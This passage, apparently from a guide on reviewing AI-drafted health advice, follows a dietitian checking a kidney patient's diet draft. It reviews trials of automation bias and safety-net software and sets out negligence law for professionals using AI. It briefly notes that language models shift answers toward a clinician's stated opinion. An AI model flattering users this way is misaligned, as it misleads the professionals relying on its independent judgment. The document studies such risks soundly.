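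The dietitian takes over the diet from here. She notices that the referral doesn't include a potassium result, and asks the doctor for one.

### Commit to a view first

Before opening the draft, the dietitian writes down what she expects: no more than 64 g of protein a day, her own estimate of his energy needs, and a potassium limit that depends on the blood test. This gives her an independent basis for checking the draft. She keeps these notes out of the prompt because language models tend to shift their answers towards a clinician's stated opinion.

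Researchers call this kind of step cognitive forcing, meaning a deliberate interruption that makes people think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out", and a rule that a physician must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation.

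But people tended to trust and like a system less when its design improved their performance. The benefit also went disproportionately to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the step may help least with the reviewers who need it most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* adds that users often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. The step also takes time, since two minutes of writing before each of 40 drafts adds up to 80 minutes of a working day.

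The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should write down their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians chose better final diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's analysis first, but that trial used an accurate AI system with no planted errors. Writing a view first probably helps most when the reviewer can catch errors that matter. It could do harm when the AI is better than the reviewer and she sticks to what she wrote. I would limit the written view to a few numbers and reserve it for clients whom a wrong plan could seriously hurt.

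### Check the output in order of harm

The dietitian now reads the whole draft, including the parts she doesn't expect to change. Xu and colleagues separate three questions that a quick reading can run together:

- Is the target right for this client?
- Do the listed meals meet the target?
- Does the total stated in the draft match what the foods add up to?

A draft could set a target of 64 g, list meals that contain 90 g, and report a total of 64 g. A reviewer who looked only at the stated numbers would approve it. Xu and colleagues therefore want someone to check the software's totals by recalculating them from a food database that suits the region. The dietitian can do this by entering the meals in her own nutrition software.

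She can't check everything equally closely, so she should start with items that are likely to be wrong, would do serious harm, and take little time to check. For this man, that means potassium, then protein, then energy. She also looks for anything she expected that is missing, such as a warning about high-potassium foods. Studies of where diet drafts fail support this order, and the failures they found clustered in kidney disease.

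A different AI system can help a reviewer look for errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested software for detecting prescribing errors in 91 scenarios. A pharmacist working with the software was more accurate than either alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone. Their overall accuracy was only 61%, so this kind of second check still leaves many errors to find.

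The dietitian then opens the source behind any claim that would change the plan and checks that the recommendation covers people with kidney disease. These checks are a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for them is indirect. The finding that citations can mislead physicians doesn't show that reading the full source keeps them from being misled.

### Decide, record the reasons and follow up

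Many AI writing tools let a user accept all suggestions with one click. Deciding on each important item separately makes it harder for someone reviewing a meal plan to approve a bad potassium limit along with six good breakfasts.

The dietitian should record a short reason for each of these decisions, such as "Protein cut from 128 g to 64 g because eGFR is 38" or "Energy target accepted, within 100 kcal of mine". If the software requires a reason only when she overrides it, accepting becomes the easier choice. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with AI, adding a confirmation step to overrides sharply increased acceptance of the AI's advice. A simulation can't show how large this effect would be among real clinicians, but requiring a reason for both choices is a simple fix.

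It is less certain that writing down reasons improves the decisions themselves. A clinic could test this by copying the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), which randomly assigned students to two groups of 65. Both groups chose whether to accept or reject eight AI writing suggestions, some deliberately flawed, but only one group had to justify each decision in writing.

The record should also include the dietitian's first view, the facts entered, the software's original draft, the software version, the date and the final plan. Without the original draft, nobody can later tell whether the software or her edits introduced an error. A dated first view may matter to jurors if the client sues.

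Advisers follow up because a plan that was right at first may no longer suit the client. They can prepare for this by writing conditions into the plan. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested an AI system that lists the unknown facts that could change a treatment, the fallback if the preferred option fails, and when to reassess. In an offline exercise, 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment strategies. The strategies averaged 53 out of 100 when the physicians worked unaided, 61 with a reference tool that used the same knowledge base, and 66 with the AI system.

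The score measured how fully a strategy met requirements set by experts, so it doesn't show that patients would do better. The system's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who had its help, so the physicians' final plans left out much of what it produced.

The dietitian can use the same format without special software. In her plan, she might specify when the man should repeat his blood tests, and ask him to contact her if his potassium rises above normal, his eGFR falls below 30 or his doctor changes a drug. The trainer sees the man every week, so he may be the first to notice rapid weight loss or new breathlessness. He should tell the dietitian about changes that affect the diet instead of adjusting it himself, and send the man to his doctor about new symptoms.

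### A randomised trial of nudges

Reading an on-screen reminder takes a professional less effort than writing her own answer first. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice to physicians in Pakistan in an earlier study, tested such reminders and posted the results in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

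The trial randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to one of two versions of the same task. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial's registration, by Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a supervised session of about 75 minutes. Everyone who opened a case's recommendation saw the same text, because physicians did not chat with the model.

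The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- An accuracy reminder at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's score on standard medical tests, so that physicians would expect some errors.
- A confidence signal for each case combined a number with a traffic light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour.

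The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group that saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the cues may recover around half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

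This is encouraging, but the interval is wide. The trial also tested both cues together, so a clinic that can use only the accuracy reminder can't assume it would get the same benefit.

The cues could also have lowered scores in cases with correct advice, by making physicians too suspicious, without this being visible in the overall score. For example, if the cues raised scores by 20 points in the three cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 5 points in the three with correct advice, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. But if only 10% of a clinic's outputs were wrong, the same cues would lower the average score by 2.5 points. Separate results for the flawed and correct cases would show whether this happened.

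The signal may also work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes than on the errors the researchers planted. The three rating models had a fair chance of spotting the planted errors, which they would not have written themselves. They are more likely to share ChatGPT's own mistakes, so the light could be green beside a wrong answer. A professional who had learned to trust the light would then be worse off than one who had never seen it.

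### Software that interrupts only when it finds a problem

Review can also reverse the roles, so that the professional does the work and the AI checks it in the background, interrupting only if it detects a possible error. Designers call this a safety net. Because the professional commits to her own view by doing the work, this arrangement has some of the benefit of cognitive forcing without adding a step.

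Before adopting this design, Penda Health used a first version of AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o and gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that the tool had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 consultations, and that clinicians had at least partly followed it in 67 of those (58%). The tool helped reduce the risk in only 118 (22%) of the 547 consultations where the clinician's own notes had raised a safety concern.

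Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Part of the gap may exist because clinicians could "follow" some harmful advice by changing nothing, whereas helpful advice usually required a change. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen.

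The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the software has found no concern. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which she may open or ignore. A red pop-up shows a serious concern, which she must acknowledge, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

Much of the work went into deciding when the check should interrupt clinicians. Penda first ran it as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the medical history, so Penda set a more lenient threshold. Late in the process, Penda added a green tick to show that no alert was coming, because clinicians had been waiting in case one appeared.

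Korom and colleagues studied the second version from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results from March onwards, after the first month of use.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
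| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 32% (22 to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1 to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. That is a useful improvement, but errors remained, even in visits where the last treatment check was green. Raters found a treatment error in 34% of those visits, compared with 68% of visits where the check was red.

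The software had much less effect before managers promoted it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not statistically significant, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. It stayed at 40% among the other clinicians, who could not see the alerts the software recorded for their visits.

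Several limitations make the results somewhat less convincing. OpenAI makes the underlying model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write more down could improve the ratings without changing the care. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance.

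### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

A stricter test followed almost immediately at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned each clinician's patients as a group. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided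 which events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, I would not read this as a benefit that narrowly missed significance.

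The trial could not have detected a small effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. Many control clinicians had probably used the earlier version of the tool, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

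Expert ratings of records from 2,000 visits again favoured the tool. Clinicians who had it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 70% higher for each. Antibiotic prescribing, malaria prescribing and patient satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Serious adverse events were rare in both groups, and the reviewers attributed none to the tool.

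In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 674 of these they had not rated the advice as unsafe. Under-reliance was evidently a much bigger problem than over-reliance in this setting.

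Together, the two studies are good evidence that safety-net software improves records and plans in experts' judgment, but they don't establish that patients recover better. A 14-day trial is also too short to tell us much about people like the trainer's client, whose kidneys could deteriorate for months before anyone noticed.

### Review in proportion to risk

A clinic can't give every output the attention that this man's diet needs. It can use VALID-Diet, a framework that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, to decide which uses need the most attention. The framework classifies a use of diet software by how serious a mistake could be, how often people would be exposed to it, how much the software does on its own, whether the harm is reversible, and whether a professional must approve the result before release.

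| Tier | Typical use | Review a clinic could require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | General education and recipe ideas | Occasional samples |
| 2 | Limited advice for a disease, where harm is usually reversible and a professional must approve each plan | Full check of targets and totals before release |
| 3 | Serious potential harm or substantial autonomy, such as severe allergy, advanced organ disease or unsupervised disease management | Professional writes the plan, or reviews it with a second specialist |

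The tiers come from Xu and colleagues, but the last column is only one way to apply them. Their framework is mainly a sequence of tests for a whole system. After the risk assessment, researchers would check the system's nutritional targets and arithmetic, then its safety and fit with individual clients, and finally how it works with professionals and whether it improves health.

If the software sent a plan directly to the trainer's client, the plan would belong in Tier 3, because the software would be managing a disease without supervision. If a dietitian had to review the plan first, it might drop to Tier 2. But kidney damage can be slow to appear and hard to reverse, so a cautious assessor would keep the plan in Tier 3. Xu and colleagues want at least two qualified people to assign the tier independently, based on the highest risk they can reasonably foresee.

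Before buying software, a clinic can test whether its protein and potassium advice takes kidney function into account. Staff enter the same client several times with an eGFR of 38, then several times with a normal value. If the advice changes no more between the two sets than it does within each one, the software isn't really using the kidney result. The test takes too long to repeat for every client, but it needs repeating after a major update.

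One serious safety failure would also restrict the affected use until someone had found the cause and retested the software, however good its average score. The rule is sensible for severe allergies, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in a small test it could restrict a good system because of one unlucky case. Nobody has yet shown that the tiers predict harm or that different assessors would assign the same ones, so a clinic should treat them as a starting point.

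### What the reviewer needs

Silvertooth (2026), a psychiatrist who served on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, writes in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* that real review requires a framework, the records, enough time to compare them, and authority to reach an independent decision. Her article is an opinion piece, but her list is close to the four conditions of meaningful review, and a clinic can check each item on it.

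One way to check whether the reviewer has enough information is to ask whether the dietitian can see the chart, the facts someone entered and the original draft. A reviewer who sees only the finished menu can't notice that the potassium result is missing. Competence depends on scope of practice as well as skill, so the trainer can't review the diet however long he spends on it.

A dietitian who reviews AI drafts needs enough time to check them. If a full review takes 25 minutes, 20 drafts take more than eight hours. A clinic that schedules 40 in an eight-hour day leaves her 12 minutes for each, without breaks, and can't blame her for skipping checks. She also needs the authority to make changes without a manager's approval and to send work back without being penalised.

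### Auditing the reviewers

An organisation can't use signatures to tell whether review works, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. It needs several measures, since any one of them can mislead.

Override rates are the easiest measure of review to collect. If one dietitian changes none of 200 AI drafts and a colleague with similar clients changes 60, the difference deserves a closer look, but it doesn't show who is right. The clinic should record what each reviewer changed as well as how often, because rewording a breakfast suggestion and correcting a potassium limit both count as one override.

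Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes. The clinic occasionally inserts a known error into a draft, and the software prevents the altered plan from reaching the client. If reviewers catch 18 of 30, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75%. Staff should know that these tests happen, even if they don't know when. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. The main weakness is that obvious planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, so the clinic should copy mistakes its software has made.

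In a sampled second review, another professional assesses the case without seeing what the original reviewer decided. The sample must include drafts that the original reviewer approved unchanged, because that is where missed errors are. In the large-scale study of Penda's first version, physicians who had trained on example cases compared the clinician's notes before the AI's advice, the advice itself and the final record to separate the risks that the advice had reduced from those it had introduced. Even trained reviewers will disagree, so a serious finding needs a second opinion.

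A small clinic learns little from reviewing a random sample of its plans. If it produces 100 plans a month, a 5% sample contains five, perhaps none of them for kidney patients. It would learn more by reviewing every high-risk plan and a few of the others.

Targets can distort any of these measures. Penda ranked clinicians by the share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, and by the end about a tenth of them had a rate of zero. But physicians in the later trial rated about 4% of red-alert advice as unsafe or somewhat unsafe. A clinician who never leaves an alert unresolved may be diligent, or may be changing good decisions to make the alert disappear. A fairer target would reward both following good advice and rejecting bad advice, although measuring that requires the more expensive second review.

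### When checking takes as long as doing the work

AI drafts save time only if reviewing and correcting them takes less time than working unaided. For a typical client:

time with AI = review time + (share of drafts that need rewriting × rewriting time)

Suppose a dietitian needs 40 minutes to write a plan from scratch or to rewrite a bad AI draft. For healthy clients, reviewing a draft takes 10 minutes and one draft in ten needs rewriting, so a plan takes 14 minutes on average. For clients with kidney disease, review takes 25 minutes and half of the drafts need rewriting, so a plan takes 45 minutes on average, five minutes longer than it would without AI.

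Cutting the review to five minutes would make the kidney plans look quick to produce, mainly because the dietitian would notice fewer of the drafts that needed rewriting. Xu and colleagues therefore say that claims of saved time mean little without figures on correction work and the risk that remains. This matters most where a clinic has already cut staff because it expected savings, since the remaining reviewers can keep up only by checking less.

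Part of the check can be automated without weakening it. Nutrition software can add up the potassium in a week's meals in seconds, and a simple rule can block any plan for a kidney patient who has no recent blood result. The dietitian can then spend her time on whether the targets are right and whether the patient will eat the food.

If review is still too slow, the dietitian can instead write those clients' plans and have the software check them for errors. In the later Penda trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, though consultations overall tended to run slightly longer with it. The clinic would then be paying for better plans without saving time. That may still be worthwhile for kidney patients, but if the software also finds few real errors, the dietitian should work without it.

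## What the duty of care requires when AI is used

A clinic that shortens its reviews to save time also takes a legal risk, because a client who comes to harm can sue for negligence. In England, and broadly in the United States, he has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the adviser owed him a duty of care.
2. Breach: the adviser's conduct fell below the standard of care.
3. Causation: the breach caused his injury.
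4. Loss: he suffered harm for which a court can award compensation.

He must show that each of these is more likely than not. He therefore has no claim for careless advice that does no harm or for careful advice that turns out badly.

England has no special liability law for AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how the ordinary rules apply to AI harm that nobody intended. It is a Legal Statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology. Courts do not have to follow it, but they may well do so. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce claims that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

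Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, wrote in the foreword that few cases in this area had reached the courts. Predictions about AI-assisted health advice therefore rest mainly on how judges have treated other tools and other mistakes.

### Where AI complicates the four steps

The duty of care is rarely in dispute when a dietitian advises her own client, but it is less clear when a gym lets a chatbot answer members' questions. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot owe a duty because it has no legal personality in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks a business would generally be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, but no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf. A dietitian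 who approves drafts for clients she never meets probably owes them a duty too, since their safety depends on her check.

To decide whether a professional breached the duty, the court needs to know how competent professionals use a tool that may be only a few months old. Expert witnesses normally supply this evidence, and any guidance from regulators also counts. The taskforce described the standard as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). For example, a way of using software that is careful enough for recipe ideas could fall short of the standard for planning a kidney diet.

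To prove causation, the client must show that he would have avoided the injury but for the breach, which lawyers call the "but for" test. This is harder when nobody can explain why the AI produced a particular answer. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's suggestion that experts could rerun the prompts and vary them to test how the system reached its output. That would help, but identical requests can produce different plans, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial. A rerun is evidence of what the software tends to produce, so it can't replace a copy of the original output.

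AI changes the fourth step, loss, the least. Loss is difficult to assess in health advice because many clients were already ill, and a court will compensate them only for the part of their decline that the bad advice caused.

### The English test of breach

English courts judge professional care by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Under it, a doctor has not breached her duty if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, even if other doctors disagree. So if some competent dietitians start from an AI draft and others always write their own plans, a court can accept both methods.

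The test could also protect a bad habit that a whole profession shares. The House of Lords dealt with that problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). According to E-lawresources' *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority*, a two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the doctor whom staff called did not come because her pager's battery was low. The boy died. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have intubated him (put a tube into his windpipe to help him breathe), and another doctor said the same.

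The House of Lords held that a judge can find a defendant negligent despite supporting professional opinion if nobody can satisfy the judge that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The Lords expected this to be rare. The boy's family lost because the Lords found a logical basis for the view that intubation carried its own risks.

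Suppose the dietitian who signed a week of meals after ten seconds calls five colleagues who testify that they do the same. She might win under *Bolam* alone, but *Bolitho* allows the judge to ask how anyone could check a kidney patient's diet in ten seconds, and to reject the evidence if the witnesses have no good answer. The law firm Pinsent Masons drew a similar lesson from the taskforce's draft, warning that even a widespread practice would not necessarily protect professionals.

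A responsible body of opinion on new software takes time to form. If a tool came out two months before the client's appointment, experts may have to reason from older tools and the vendor's test results. A dietitian who used the tool cautiously would then be easier to defend than one who relied on it because it was new and impressive.

### Telling the client about risks

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and reasonable alternatives to it, so *Bolam* does not govern what a doctor must tell a patient. An obstetrician had not warned a pregnant woman with diabetes of a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. They did become stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries.

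A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A doctor therefore can't defend her failure to disclose a material risk by showing that her colleagues wouldn't have disclosed it either.

A professional may also have to disclose that she used AI, but this is less certain. One argument against requiring disclosure is that patients care about a plan's risks, and a properly checked plan is no riskier because software drafted it. That argument fails if nobody checked the plan, or if the software is known to do badly on cases like the patient's. A man with kidney disease, for example, would probably want to know if the software does badly on kidney patients.

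The taskforce went further than this argument requires and expects professionals to be able to "explain (at a minimum, in broad terms)" how the AI they intend to use works. Telling the client about the AI does not lower the standard of care, though. The professional must still choose and supervise the tool with reasonable care, as Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* points out.

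A client who sues over non-disclosure must also prove causation by showing that he would have chosen differently if he had known, and that the other choice would have avoided the loss. If he would have accepted the AI-drafted plan anyway, the non-disclosure did not cause his loss.

### The US standard and the tugs without radios

US malpractice law varies by state, but courts generally compare a physician with competent physicians in the same field and similar circumstances. They have traditionally given great weight to customary practice in the profession. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case, is usually cited for the opposite view, that a customary practice can still be negligent.

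Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed a forecast that would have sent them into harbour. Although most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* records that later courts still quote this passage. According to Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper*, the rule of the case is that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

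Hand and the House of Lords both limited a profession's power to set its own standard of care, but Hand gave judges more discretion. He thought the court decides what care requires, with custom as evidence. Under *Bolitho*, the judge starts from professional opinion and may reject it only if it has no logical basis.

In 1947 Hand put his reasoning into a formula. A precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

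B < P × L

Suppose software for checking diets against a client's drugs costs $5 per client, including the time staff spend on false alarms. If it prevents a $50,000 injury in one client in 2,000, its expected benefit is $25 per client, and a clinic that doesn't use it looks careless. If it prevents one in only one client in 20,000, the benefit is $2.50, and the clinic can reasonably do without it.

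Courts seldom do this calculation in malpractice cases, and the inputs are usually unknown. The formula still helps correct careless comparisons between AI and the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Those radios were cheap and gave crews forecasts they could act on. An AI tool that raises many false alarms imposes a burden beyond its price, and nobody can reliably estimate P for a tool that has not been tested on similar clients.

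### What counts as negligent use

In the taskforce's view, the duty to use reasonable skill and care covers AI in the same way as any other tool. Its examples of how a professional could breach that duty include:

- failing to investigate an AI system before using it for client work, particularly one that is new or comes from an untested provider
- failing to make sure that someone has tested it enough for the task
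- failing to understand its limits, or to be open with clients about its use
- putting confidential information into a system that isn't secure
- failing to oversee its outputs, which may include looking for errors and bias.

Legal Futures reports that the taskforce considered a professional who fails to exercise oversight "likely to be found negligent". Clyde & Co add that a clinician who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough will struggle to show that she used it with reasonable care.

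These duties depend on a person's role. A hospital can test diet software before buying it, but an employed dietitian usually can't, and a court would probably not blame her for trusting her employer's tests. It could blame her for using a free chatbot for kidney patients when her employer had approved a different tool.

Choosing a poor tool is also not enough to make a professional liable. If the dietitian used an untested chatbot but caught all its errors, her client has lost nothing.

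### Negligence through not using AI

The taskforce also concluded that a professional could be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of the profession would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost; an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review; and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for searching a huge number of documents.

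The examples are narrower than the headlines about them, because in each one the tool either works very well or does something people can't practically do by hand. The conclusion follows from ordinary negligence law, though A&O Shearman's *AI liability* suggests that some readers may find it surprising. For example, a doctor who refused to use X-rays would be negligent now, though not before they were invented.

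Such a claim would be hard to prove. The patient would need evidence that the tool works for people like him, and the performance of the Epic sepsis model showed how much a tool's effectiveness can vary between hospitals. Under *Bolam*, the radiologist could answer that a responsible body of radiologists still worked without the tool. The patient would then have to persuade the judge that those radiologists' reasons didn't withstand logical analysis. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) add in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that professionals differ widely in the resources and support they have, which makes a common standard hard to define.

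The patient must also prove causation, which means showing that using the tool would have made a difference. If the tool would have flagged 90% of tumours like his, it would probably have flagged this one, but at only 40% he has not shown causation.

If dismissing the flag would have been negligent, the radiologist can't escape liability by arguing that she would have dismissed it anyway. The doctor in *Bolitho* made the same kind of argument about intubation. Under that case, a court asks both what the defendant would actually have done and whether doing that would have been negligent.

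The argument that the duty of care requires using AI is currently weak for dietitians. No trial described so far has shown that clients end up healthier when dietitians use AI to draft plans, so a competent dietitian has good grounds for writing her own. A claim for failing to use software would be more plausible if the software did a narrow job reliably, such as checking a prescription for dangerous drug combinations.

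Even if professionals had a duty to use such a tool, they would not have to follow its output. Clyde & Co note that liability for not using AI may seem to conflict with the demand for human oversight. The two are compatible if professionals must consider the output but can reject it for a good reason.

### Duties that an organisation cannot hand over

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. A clinic would therefore normally have to pay if its dietitian negligently approved a bad AI draft. It can't be vicariously liable for the software, because software isn't a person.

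A patient could have no claim if a hospital's diagnostic software gives a wrong answer that no reasonable clinician would have spotted. The clinician who relied on that answer has not breached her duty, so there is no negligence by an employee for which the hospital could be liable.

Some organisations, however, owe non-delegable duties, which they can't discharge by passing the work to somebody else. An English hospital owes such a duty to its patients. The taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final Statement. In its view, an NHS trust, the body that runs public hospitals, can't escape liability for a defect in a diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. It can then ask the developer for a contribution under the Civil Liability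 (Contribution) Act 1978.

It is uncertain how far this goes. Clyde & Co accept that the trust can't simply blame a defective tool, but they expect a claim to fail if the clinician's reliance on a wrong output was reasonable. These positions are consistent if the developer was careless, because the trust would then be liable for the developer's fault. If the clinician, the trust and the developer all took reasonable care, it is hard to say what duty the trust has breached, and the patient may receive no compensation.

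The taskforce's examples of non-delegable duties were those that hospitals owe patients and employers owe staff. A gym probably doesn't owe a similar duty to a client who asks for a diet, so the client would normally have to show that someone was at fault.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The best-known English decision on unchecked AI output, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), concerns lawyers in two cases that the court dealt with together. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, challenged a council's refusal to house a homeless man while it reviewed its decision about him. Her written argument cited five cases that did not exist and misstated the relevant statute. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 citations given to the court were to invented cases. The claimant had produced the citations with AI tools and other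 online sources, and his solicitor used them without checking.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The judges compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee.

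The judges never established that Forey had used AI, which she denied. In their view, either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to prison. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred her and both solicitors to their respective regulators.

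These sanctions protect the court and the other side, whereas negligence law compensates the client. The requirements differ accordingly:

| Consequence | What someone must prove | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contempt of court | The lawyer knew the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true | The public, through the courts |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused a party unnecessary costs | The party who bore the costs |
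| Damages for negligence | A breach of the duty owed to the client that caused the client loss | The client |

Carelessness alone, however serious, is not contempt. The solicitor in the bank case avoided contempt proceedings because the judges accepted that he hadn't realised the citations were fake. One citation was to a decision attributed to the judge dealing with the case, which nobody trying to deceive her would have chosen.

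In the housing case, an earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. The client had little to sue for, because by the time of that hearing the council had given him somewhere to live and his claim was over. He might have had a negligence claim if a judge had used the court's power to throw out a good case because of the fake citations.

Forey's lawyers argued that her legal points were sound and that real cases supported them. The judges said that this entirely missed the point. In a negligence claim, however, the same argument could be a complete defence. For example, a client who follows a correct meal plan suffers no loss, even if the dietitian who forwarded it included an invented reference.

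Hughes-Williams and Brain report the taskforce's view that a barrister who leaves invented authorities in a document has breached a duty of care. That view therefore covers only breach, the second of the four steps. The case is useful for health advice mainly because of what the judges said about checking. A dietitian could reasonably expect a court to treat a chatbot's draft like a trainee's work, which she may use but must verify.

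### The trainer passes on the draft unread

Suppose the trainer gives the man the chatbot's plan without reading it. The man, whose eGFR is 38, should eat at most 64 g of protein a day, but he eats 128 g a day for five months. His eGFR falls to 28.

The trainer probably owed the man a duty of care, since the man paid him for advice and could be expected to follow it. A breach should also be easy to show, because a competent trainer asks about a client's health and does not give an individual diet to someone with kidney disease. If the court instead judged the trainer as a dietitian, because he took on a dietitian's work, he would fail that standard too.

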